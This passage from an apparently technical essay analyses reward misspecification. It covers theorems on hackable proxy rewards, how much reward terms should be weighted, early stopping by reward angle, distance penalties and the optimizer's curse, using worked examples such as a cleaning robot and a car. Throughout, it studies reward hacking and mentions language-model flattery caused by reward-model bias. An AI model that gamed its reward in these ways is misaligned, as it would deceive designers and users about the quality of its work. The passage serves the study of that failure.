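Someone therefore has to change the proxy in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who revises it at regular intervals can get steady improvement, as long as the machine is efficient and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. Without efficiency, the machine might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. To be safe in the worst case, the person would then have to switch the machine off immediately.

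The paper also combines revision with a machine that holds every missing attribute constant. The person puts only two attributes in the proxy, the most and the least sensitive, and keeps updating the choice. This process leads to the best possible state, so in principle a reward with two terms can do as well as a complete one.

Both requirements are demanding. The person has to know which attributes matter most at each stage, and the machine has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult. Still, they use their theorems to argue for rewards that people keep revising, rather than for simply writing longer ones.

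### Effort goes where the measurements are

Economists had already studied a similar problem with human workers. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that people with several tasks shift effort from the hard-to-measure tasks to the easy-to-measure ones. A school that pays teachers by exam results, for instance, can expect them to spend less time on what the exams don't test.

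In the March preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI systems. They assume that good work has $N$ separate qualities, that the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, and that the system responds to the evaluation and has limited effort to divide among the qualities. They also assume that more effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

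The designer gives quality $i$ a true weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it with weight $r_i$ if it covers it. The system then behaves as if it were maximising the sum of the qualities under these effective weights:

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the system's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by an already acquired tendency to do what the designer wants. If $\lambda$ is one half and all the weights are 1, a covered quality has an effective weight of 1 and an uncovered one has an effective weight of one half.

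By Proposition 1, uncovered qualities never get more effort than in the allocation that is best for the designer, and usually get less. The overall result is always worse than under that allocation. In the proof, the ratio of effective weight to true weight is $1-\lambda$ for an uncovered quality and higher for every covered one, so effort shifts towards the covered qualities.

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that reward hacking in language models also comes partly from omissions, such as a verifier that never checks the reasoning behind an answer, and partly from strong optimisation. Wang and Huang prove their result, but for a much simpler setting.

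### More coverage can make things worse

Proposition 1 proves that some loss exists whenever coverage is incomplete. Defenders of complex rewards also need to show that the loss shrinks as coverage grows, which doesn't follow from the proposition.

Suppose that good work has 12 qualities, that every true weight and reward weight is 1, that $\lambda$ is one half, and that effort $e$ produces quality $2\sqrt e$. The system then puts four times as much effort into a covered quality as into an uncovered one. If the evaluation covers a share $x$ of the qualities, the system achieves

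$$\frac{1+x}{\sqrt{1+3x}}$$

of the best possible value. An evaluation that covers one quality out of 12 loses about 3.1 per cent. Covering four loses 5.7 per cent, covering eight loses 3.8 per cent and covering eleven loses 1.0 per cent. With no evaluation at all, nothing is lost.

Adding terms to a short evaluation makes the outcome worse at first. When the evaluation covers no qualities, the system's acquired tendencies spread its effort in exactly the right proportions. Each quality added to the evaluation draws effort away from those left out, and this imbalance does the most harm when the evaluation covers a sizeable minority of the qualities.

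If the evaluation drives nearly all of the system's behaviour, however, every added term helps. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the share of the best value that the system achieves approaches $\sqrt{x}$. Covering one of the 12 qualities yields about 29 per cent of the best value, covering four yields 58 per cent, and covering eight yields 82 per cent.

A program that learns a racing game from scratch is probably close to this case, because only the reward guides it. A language model usually begins reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training, some of which serve its users' interests, so the lower value of $\lambda$ may describe it better, though neither judgment follows from the theorem alone.

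This gap affects Wang and Huang's argument about agents that use tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one new quality to check, such as whether the system uses it correctly, and that a fixed share of pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the output of one suits the other. If one pair in five does, ten tools add 19 qualities and 100 tools add 1,090. With one check per tool, coverage falls from 53 per cent to 9 per cent. In general, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

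The calculation is sound if the assumptions hold. Wang and Huang then conclude, in Proposition 2(c), that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage. This conclusion relies on distortion rising steadily as coverage falls, but Proposition 1, which they cite for this, doesn't establish it. In the example with 12 qualities, the loss never exceeds 5.7 per cent, and with more qualities it shrinks towards zero as coverage does.

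They also consider whether one reward model could judge an agent's whole performance, and reply that a single score covers only one dimension, however large the model. But the true reward is also a single score, and a system that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. A single score can therefore reflect many qualities, though a reward model may leave some out or weight them badly.

Wang and Huang propose a distortion index that designers could calculate before deployment, equal to a quality's effective weight divided by its true weight. They say that if every quality responds to effort in the same way, the one with the higher index gets more effort, but this also requires equal true weights. With $\lambda$ at one half, an uncovered quality with a true weight of 10 has an effective weight of 5 and an index of 0.5. A covered quality with a true weight of 1 and a reward weight of 2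 has an effective weight and an index of 1.5, so it gets less effort despite its higher index. Designers can still use the index as a warning that a reward model favours pleasing answers over accurate ones, a bias that Wang and Huang use to explain flattery by language models.

A software library for studying reward models, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), includes a version of the index. It estimates how well a set of test probes covers each quality and reports the shortfall. This is a practical measure of what the tests miss, but it leaves out the true weights and $\lambda$, so it cannot predict how a system will divide its effort.

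### No reward is complete

Critics can also use these theorems against complex rewards. Theorem 2 applies to every proxy that leaves anything out, whether it includes 999 of 1,000 attributes or only one. If nobody can write the complete list, a longer reward has the same flaw and more parts to check. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* gives a reason to doubt that anyone could complete the list. It points to several impossibility theorems from ethics, which arise where independent goals cannot be reduced to one another and seem to rule out a satisfactory formal specification.

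The objection shows that Theorem 2 doesn't prove longer rewards are safe. But length may still matter, since the theorem establishes only that losses can exceed any limit if the floors are low enough. For given floors, the losses can differ greatly, as they did between −9.1 and −28.6. This comparison assumes that the added terms are sound, however, and a term with the wrong weight can itself cause harm.

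The choice of terms can matter more than their number. Suppose that in the exponential example only one attribute has a floor of −10 and the other three have floors of −1. A proxy covering only those three ends near −9.1 because it omits the attribute with the −10 floor. A proxy covering only that attribute lets the other three fall to −1 but does much better, ending near −1.9.

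## What the theorems on hackable rewards decide

In the examples so far, the damage from an incomplete proxy depended on how low the neglected attributes could fall and how much had to be given up for each further gain. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about either. They ask whether raising a proxy, short or long, can ever be guaranteed not to lower the true reward. The answer depends mostly on which policies the system can choose from.

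### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Let $J_1$ be a policy's value under the true reward and $J_2$ its value under the proxy. The two rewards form a hackable pair if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A system that switched from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would score higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward. If no two policies are related in this way, the pair of rewards is unhackable. The pair can be unhackable even if one reward scores two policies equally and the other ranks one above the other.

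The definition covers every pair of policies because Skalse and colleagues did not want to guess which ones would arise during training. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2021) in which a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Two kinds of proxy are always unhackable. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but it gives the system nothing to learn from. An equivalent reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Doubling the true reward or adding a potential-based bonus to it produces an equivalent reward. The question is whether a useful proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent.

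A coarser version of the true reward is the obvious candidate for an unhackable proxy. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it turns at least one of the true reward's strict preferences between policies into a tie, reverses none of them, and keeps all of the true reward's ties. Every simplification is unhackable, but some unhackable proxies are not simplifications.

### A robot with three rooms

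Skalse and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The reward is the total value of the cleaned rooms. A list gives the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order, so [1, 1, 1] means that each room is worth 1 point.

Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the designer leaves out the kitchen, which gives the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it contains at least one more room from the attic and bedroom. The other set can make up only one room, by including the kitchen, so at best it ties on the true reward.

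If the designer leaves out the bedroom as well, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 under the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, while under the true reward they earn 1 and 2. The pair is hackable because the two rewards rank these options in opposite orders.

Having fewer terms does not explain why the second proxy fails. In a house with 40 rooms worth 1 point each, a proxy that rewards 38 of them scores any one of those rooms higher than the two unrewarded rooms together. It is therefore hackable despite its 38 terms, while the two-term proxy for the smaller house is not.

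A designer can also keep all the terms but ignore differences between their values. Let the true reward be [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy [1, 1, 1], which counts clean rooms. The best single room is worth 2 points and the worst pair is worth 2.5, so counting rooms never reverses the true ranking. It only creates ties, which makes this proxy a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone, worth 3.

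From these cases, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can safely omit things if their total value is less than that of any single thing it includes. But a proxy can follow this rule of thumb and still be unsafe. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.7 for the kitchen, and the proxy omits the kitchen, which is worth less than either of the other rooms. Under the proxy, the bedroom alone scores higher than the attic and kitchen together, by 1.5 to 1, but the true values are 1.5 and 1.7. To be safe, the omitted value must be no larger than the smallest difference between two totals under the proxy, which here is 0.5.

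That difference can shrink quickly as the proxy gets longer. Ten rooms worth between 1 and 2 points each give 1,024 possible totals, all between 0 and 20. If no two totals are equal, at least two must be within about 0.02 of each other. Leaving out an eleventh room worth only 0.05 would then make the proxy hackable. In their appendix, Skalse and colleagues say they found no simple rule for which rooms can safely be left out, and that a designer may have to compare the sets of rooms directly.

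### Why random choices remove the safe proxies

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable relative to the true reward [1, 1, 1] when the robot is limited to the eight fixed policies, under which it either cleans a room or doesn't. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. For example, one policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the second scores higher on the true reward, by 1.5 to 0.6.

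Omitting the kitchen was safe before because any two different proxy totals were at least 1 point apart, and the kitchen's value was too small to reverse that gap. With random choices, two policies' proxy totals can be arbitrarily close, so omitting a room of any value can reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. Counting rooms fails for the same reason when their true values are [1, 1.5, 2]. Always cleaning the attic scores higher on the count than cleaning the kitchen nine times out of ten (1 versus 0.9), though the true values are 1 and 1.8.

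Marking outcomes pass or fail causes a similar problem. Suppose a car can make a harsh, firm or gentle stop, with true values of 0, 6 and 10, and the proxy gives 1 point for a gentle stop and 0 for the others. If the car always stops the same way, the proxy is a simplification. But a car that tosses a coin to choose between harsh and gentle stops scores higher on the proxy than one that always stops firmly (0.5 against 0) and lower on the true reward (5 against 6). Skalse and colleagues give a comparable example in which a step function stands in for a smooth curve.

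Their Theorem 1 generalizes these cases. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the available policies contain an open set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. An open set here is, roughly, a policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes to its action probabilities.

This is because value is linear in the visit counts. For the robot, the probabilities of cleaning the three rooms can serve as visit counts, so each policy is a point in a cube. All policies with the same true reward lie on a flat plane, and so do all policies with the same proxy reward. If the two planes through a point tilt differently, they cut the space around it into four wedges. Compared with their values at the point, both rewards are higher in one wedge, both are lower in another, and one is higher and the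 other lower in the remaining two. An open set of policies contains a small ball around some point, so it includes policies from all four wedges.

For example, a policy might clean each room with probability 0.5. Raising the attic's probability by 0.001 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.01 raises the proxy [1, 1, 0] by 0.001 but lowers the true reward by 0.009. The designer can avoid such steps only if the planes are parallel. The proxy then ranks the policies either in the same order as the true reward or in reverse order, and reverse order makes it the worst kind of hackable proxy. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so it has no such planes.

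| True reward | Proxy | Robot that never chooses at random | Robot that may choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | Unhackable | Hackable |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Hackable | Hackable |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | Unhackable | Hackable |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Hackable | Hackable |
| [1, 1, 1] | [2, 2, 2] | Unhackable | Unhackable |

In a task with many steps, changing the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the system reaches later states. Value is therefore no longer linear in those probabilities, but it is still linear in the visit counts. Skalse and colleagues prove that an open set of policies always corresponds to an open set of visit counts, which lets them apply the same geometry to those counts.

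Corollary 2 shows that designers can't avoid the problem by ignoring bad policies, even though a competent learner will not end up with them. The set of policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the optimum contains an open set, however small the distance. So does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. The planes have the same tilt everywhere, so any disagreement between two rewards about bad policies also appears, on a smaller scale, among good ones.

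*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves Theorem 1 differently, by comparing the directions in which the two values rise fastest at each policy. Unless those directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. The same proof covers a correct reward in an inaccurate simulator. If the simulator and the real environment rank policies differently, and neither treats all policies alike, some policy will score higher than another in simulation but lower in reality. For cars and robots that train in simulators, even a perfect reward function, whatever its length, would not remove this source of exploits.

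### When the system has finitely many policies

If there are finitely many states and actions, there are also finitely many deterministic policies. By Theorem 2, for any finite set of policies, with one exception, and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

The proof gradually turns the true reward into its own negative. Every strict preference has reversed by the end, so each must have become a tie along the way. When the first new tie appears, no preference has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable. The argument would fail only if all the preferences became ties at the same moment, which would leave a trivial reward.

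Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two policies have different visit counts, which does not guarantee that some proxy avoids being equivalent, trivial or hackable. Suppose there are just two policies and the first has the higher true reward. A proxy can rank them the same way, tie them or reverse them, which makes it equivalent, trivial or hackable respectively. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this also happens whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line. For example, if a robot can clean one room never, half the time or always, any reward must rank these policies in that order, in reverse or equally. The corrected theorem therefore requires visit counts that do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the gap as a minor oversight, and the correction excludes only rare cases.

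Theorem 2 offers designers little practical help. The proof stops at the first tie, so the proxy it guarantees may differ from the true reward only in treating two policies as equal, and may be just as long and hard to write. The proof's method also starts from the true reward, and a designer who had that would not need a proxy.

Theorem 3 gives the condition under which a true reward has a nontrivial simplification. A simplification must keep every existing tie, so each tie restricts the values the proxy can assign. Such a simplification exists if those restrictions still let the proxy vary in some way other than multiplying the whole reward by a constant. Otherwise, every proxy that keeps the ties is equivalent to the true reward, trivial, or fully reversed.

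The robot example includes one reward that can be simplified and one that can't. Under [1, 1, 1], the three rooms tie when cleaned alone. A proxy that assigns a number to each room and keeps these ties must give all three the same number, so no proxy of this form is a simplification. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable for the eight fixed policies, but it isn't a simplification because it ranks the attic above the kitchen, and the two tie under the true reward. Under [1, 1.5, 2], the eight sets of rooms all have different totals, so there are no ties to keep, and counting rooms is a simplification. Of these two rewards, the one that is easier to describe is the one a designer can't simplify.

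Even when a simplification exists, the designer cannot choose freely which distinctions to erase. Suppose she wants the attic not to matter when the bedroom and kitchen are clean. Cleaning all three rooms must then earn the same total reward as cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen, so the attic must be worth 0. But then the attic doesn't matter whether or not the other rooms are clean.

Skalse and colleagues find similar limits in an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, and any reward function that gives three of them the same value also gives it to the fourth.

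### What this means for the number of terms

None of these theorems depends on how many terms a reward function has. In the house with 40 rooms worth 1 point each, suppose the robot may choose at random which rooms to clean. One designer writes a term for every room but gives the kitchen 0.99 points instead of 1. Another rewards only a clean attic. Both proxies are hackable by Theorem 1, which doesn't distinguish between them.

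The longer proxy ranks cleaning only the attic with probability 0.995 above cleaning only the kitchen with certainty. That choice loses 0.005 points of true reward, and no reversal under this proxy can lose more than 0.01. The shorter proxy ranks a robot that always cleans only the attic above one that always cleans every other room and cleans the attic 999 times in 1,000. That choice loses nearly 39 points. Theorem 1 puts the two proxies in the same category, even though the shorter one can lose thousands of times more true reward.

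The theorem therefore partly supports both sides of the dispute. Defenders of complex rewards can argue that leaving out anything the designer values makes a proxy hackable. But a proxy that includes nearly everything is still hackable, and so is a complete one with one slightly wrong weight. Defenders of simple rewards can reply that complex rewards are almost never exactly right. But simple rewards are safe by this standard only if they rank policies exactly as the true reward does, as a reward for winning does when the designer cares only about winning.

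Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards must encode broad human values, even for narrow tasks. Suppose a designer wants to reward a robot for one job without encouraging it to act against people's wider values. If those wider values are the true reward, the reward for the job is a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to them, so the two rewards form a hackable pair.

The first step follows from Theorem 1 if values can be written as a reward function, which Skalse and colleagues note some scholars dispute. The theorem supports broad rewards only if they are exactly right, because a reward that encodes broad values imperfectly is also hackable. This weakens the second step's support for long rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or using methods that do not maximise a reward, such as imitating people, rather than simply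 writing longer rewards. They also expect rewards learned from data to be hackable, and advise designers to use them for training in a controlled setting and check the resulting policy before deploying it.

They warn against drawing strong conclusions, partly because the definition treats the two rewards symmetrically and so also counts policies that do well on the true reward but badly on the proxy, like that of the dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying because a system may find one early in training, and its good true performance at that stage may lead the designer to trust the proxy. Further training then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

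The definition also doesn't account for how much true reward a reversal loses or how likely training is to reach it. Skalse and colleagues propose counting only reversals that lose more than some threshold, or weighting reversals by probability, but leave both ideas to later work. The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares the proxy's optimal policy with a base policy, already distinguishes the two proxies for the 40-room house. The optimal policy for the longer proxy cleans every room, so no base policy can do better. An optimal policy for the shorter one may clean only the attic, which is worse than a base policy that cleans half the house.

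A hackable pair also doesn't mean that training will move towards a reversal. If training on [1, 1, 0] makes the three-room robot clean the attic and bedroom more often, the true reward rises too, unless the robot then cleans the kitchen less, for example because its battery charge is limited.

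## When an added term helps and when it hurts

Theorem 1 puts a proxy with one slightly wrong weight in the same category as a proxy that omits nearly everything. A designer deciding whether to add a term needs a finer measure. A new term usually removes some omission error but adds some term error, because nobody measures or weights anything perfectly. Defenders of complex rewards expect the error removed to be larger than the error added, and defenders of simple rewards expect the opposite, which is their first real disagreement.

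### A third term at the wrong weight

A simple recommender model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows when each side is right. It has four equally valued attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. A system that maximises a weighted sum of the attributes ends with each one in proportion to its weight, so correctly weighted proxies covering one, two, three and four attributes yield utilities of 10, 14.1, 17.3 and 20.

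Suppose a designer starts with two attributes at the correct weight of 1 and adds a third at weight $w$. Utility becomes

$$\frac{10\,(2+w)}{\sqrt{2+w^2}}.$$

This beats 14.1 only if $(2+w)^2>2(2+w^2)$, which simplifies to $w<4$, so overweighting a relevant term more than fourfold is worse than leaving it out. At $w=5$, for example, the utility is 13.5. Underweighting is much safer, because any positive weight below 1 still gives some improvement. At a quarter of the correct weight, the new term raises utility to 15.7.

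A fourfold error is easy to make when the terms have different units. A designer who adds a penalty for jerky steering to a reward for metres travelled has no natural way to convert one into the other, and entering the distance in centimetres instead of metres would make its weight wrong by a factor of 100.

The margin also shrinks as the reward gets longer. With $k$ correctly weighted terms already in place, an overweighted one still helps as long as

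$$w<\frac{2k}{k-1}.$$

There is no limit with one term in place, a limit of 3 with three terms, and a limit of about 2.3 with seven. The limit never falls below 2. In this model, a designer who is sure of getting each weight right to within a factor of two can therefore keep adding terms without doing harm, provided the earlier ones are right.

That holds only for terms that measure something the designer values. Suppose the third term instead rewards a fifth attribute that uses the same budget but adds nothing to utility, such as staying in the centre of the lane for its own sake. Any positive weight on this term lowers utility, and a weight of 1 lowers it from 14.1 to 11.5.

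### Why the loss depends on the shape of the limits

The share of the best possible utility that a proxy achieves in this model has a simple geometric meaning. Write the proxy's weights as a vector $v$ and the true weights as a vector $t$. The system ends at the point $10\,v/\lVert v\rVert$, which is 10 units from the origin in the direction of $v$, while the best point is 10 units away in the direction of $t$. The share is therefore

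$$\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Two correct terms out of four give an angle of 45 degrees and a share of 71 per cent. A correct third term narrows the angle to 30 degrees and raises the share to 87 per cent, and a third term at weight 4 widens it to 45 degrees again.

The cosine rule holds because the feasible set, the set of outcomes that the limits allow, is round. With a different shape, the same error in the weights can reduce utility much more or not at all. If each attribute could reach 5 without lowering the others, every proxy with four positive weights would achieve the full utility of 20.

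In the exponential example with a floor of −10, leaving out the third term is far worse than overweighting it. Adding the term with the correct weight raised utility from −18.6 to −9.1, and adding it at weight 5 would still have raised utility to −10.1. The designer would do better without the term only if it were overweighted by a factor of more than about 590. When a neglected attribute can fall a long way, even a badly weighted term for it is usually better than none.

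### The angle between two reward functions

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues apply the same idea to reward functions in general. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a vector with one number for each action in each state. Part of that vector, such as any potential-based bonus, does not affect the ranking of policies. They remove such parts from both rewards and measure the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

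This measure distinguishes the two proxies for the house with 40 equally valuable rooms. The proxy that gives the kitchen 0.99 points instead of 1 is about 0.09 degrees from the true reward, and the proxy that rewards only the attic is about 81 degrees away.

The set of achievable visit counts has flat faces and corners, unlike the round set in the recommender model, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random. Suppose two numbers describe a car's behaviour, comfort $c$ and progress $p$. Neither can be negative, and $c+2p$ can be at most 10. The true reward is $c+p$, but the designer has given progress three times its proper weight, so the proxy is $c+3p$. The angle between the true reward and the proxy is about 27 degrees.

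Training starts at $c=1$ and $p=1$ and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it adds 3 units of progress for each unit of comfort, until it reaches the limit at $c=2$ and $p=4$. By then the true reward has risen from 2 to 6. After that, training can raise the proxy only by moving along the limit, giving up 2 units of comfort for each unit of progress. This raises the proxy from 14 to 15, but the car ends at $c=0$ and $p=5$, where the true reward has fallen to 5.

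Karwowski and colleagues explain that if the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the faces, the first straight stretch always raises the true reward. The path turns each time it hits a face, and the true reward may fall after a turn. The proxy also gains less per unit of distance on each new stretch, and the smaller that gain, the more easily the true reward can fall.

Corners also make the effect of an added term abrupt. If the car's reward starts as progress alone and the designer adds comfort at a weight below 0.5, the optimum does not move and the true reward stays at 5. Above 0.5, the optimum jumps to $c=10$ and $p=0$, where the true reward reaches its maximum of 10. The misweighted proxy in the example gives comfort a third of the weight of progress, so it has the same optimum as a proxy with no comfort term.

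### Stopping before the true reward falls

A designer who can put an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle can stop training in time. Let $J_2$ be the value under the proxy, $F$ the visit counts and $R_2$ the proxy's vector after removing the parts that make no difference. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is to stop at policy $\pi_i$ if the next stretch would give

$$\frac{J_2(\pi_{i+1})-J_2(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_2\rVert.$$

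The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. In the car example, the threshold is about 1.41. The first stretch gains 3.16 per unit and the second only 0.45, so training stops at the turn, where the true reward peaks. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 8 degrees, the threshold would fall below 0.45 and training would continue. Continuing would be right, because every true reward within 8 degrees of this proxy rises along the second stretch.

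A correct added term narrows the angle, so training can run further before it has to stop. An overweighted term can widen the angle without the designer knowing, and the guarantee fails if the true angle exceeds $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive assessment of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

The experiments testing the theory used small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. Each one blended a randomly drawn true reward with a second random reward to make proxies at increasing distances from the true one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the system optimised the proxy harder. This figure doesn't estimate how often real rewards go wrong, because the proxies were not designed to capture a goal. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between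 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the given angle of the proxy could start to fall, and in most cases the actual true reward would have kept rising.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

The angle treats all directions in which behaviour could change alike, including ones that no designer had in mind. *Correlated Proxies* starts from how designers choose a proxy. They imagine typical behaviour and pick something that correlates with what they want. The paper therefore measures the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and it requires $r$ to be positive.

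If the four attributes vary independently and equally under the base policy, $r$ equals the cosine from the recommender model. With two correct terms, $r$ is 0.71. Adding a third at the correct weight raises it to 0.87, but adding the third at weight 4 leaves it at 0.71. Attributes do not usually vary equally, though. Suppose human drivers have a collision in one second out of a million, each collision lowers the true reward by 100 points, and everything else in the true reward varies with a standard deviation of 1. A proxy that omits collisions and is otherwise perfect still has a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward, so correlation alone barely reflects the missing term.

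The paper's main theorem corrects for this by counting how far a policy departs from the base policy. Scale the visit counts so that they add up to 1, and write them as $\mu_\pi$ for the new policy and $\mu_b$ for the base policy. The departure is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_b(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)}.$$

Dividing by $\mu_b$ makes behaviour that is rare under the base policy count heavily. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy on the two rewards, each in standard deviations. Then

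$$G_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1r\left(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and the departure is 1, the subtracted amount is 0.6. If the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain.

Now suppose training on the proxy without a collision term produces a car that crashes in one second out of a hundred. The car loses about 1 point of true reward per second. The crashes alone contribute about 100 to $\chi^2$, so the subtracted amount is also about 1, despite the correlation of 0.995. The omission shows up in the bound only once the car starts doing something that people almost never do.

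Training can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theorem suggests setting $\lambda$ to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, so the penalty can be weaker when the proxy is better. Language-model training usually penalises changes in the system's choice of actions, which can miss slow drift. In a simulation of people with diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stayed close to it in its actions but let glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visit counts catches such drift because it depends on which states the system reaches.

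*Correlated Proxies* compared the true reward in five settings. The figures below are medians over five runs. The penalised runs use the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
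| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every setting, but adding the penalty made it do better, with the proxy's terms unchanged. In traffic and glucose control, training with the penalty achieved around 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions, it achieved only about 11 per cent, so adding a term for that cost might still have helped. These results are somewhat favourable because they use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer could not identify without the true reward.

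The bound has limits too. For every correlation between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an environment in which some policy improves on both rewards but the bound never guarantees an improvement. Distance from the base policy is also only a rough guide to harm. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, all worthless, where the proxy gives the second output 1 point. The base policy picks each output a third of the time. A policy that picks the first output 70 per cent of the time is far from the base policy but earns less undeserved reward than it does. A policy that barely differs from the base policy earns more if it picks the second output 40 per cent of the time.

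### Learning the weights from data

Designers can also estimate the weights from human judgements, which makes choosing the number of terms a statistical problem. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a simple version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model turns each prompt and reply into a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. People compare pairs of replies, and designers then choose the weights that make those people's choices most probable. The list had 768 features for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3, so such a reward can have thousands of weights.

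The error in each weight shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. With the same data, a function with more adjustable weights has more errors in total. If a feature never differs between the two replies, the comparisons give no information about its weight, which may be badly wrong without making the model's predictions on the data any worse.

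Maximisation makes these errors worse than they look. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. If several options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the option picked is the one with the most favourable error. The average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

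*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers options whose true values differ. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does, and that excess is zero on average for the best option.

The curse weakens when the options are easy to tell apart. In figures from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper, the average disappointment with three options is 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The curse also weakens when the errors are correlated, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option ranks first. This is one reason to worry about a flexible reward function more than its average error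 would suggest. A function with few adjustable parts tends to misjudge similar policies in similar ways, while one with thousands can misjudge each of them separately, and training will favour the policies it overrates.

### How much data a longer reward needs

Suppose the designer values 64 attributes, four with a true weight of 1 and 60 with a true weight of 0.1. The feasible set is again round with a radius of 10, but attributes may now be negative. The designer estimates each weight from $n$ comparisons, with an independent error whose standard deviation is $2/\sqrt n$. One reward includes only the four important terms, and the other includes all 64. The best possible value is 21.4. Averaging over the errors gives approximately these results:

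| Comparisons | Terms | Value under the fitted reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 64 | 26.8 | 17.2 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
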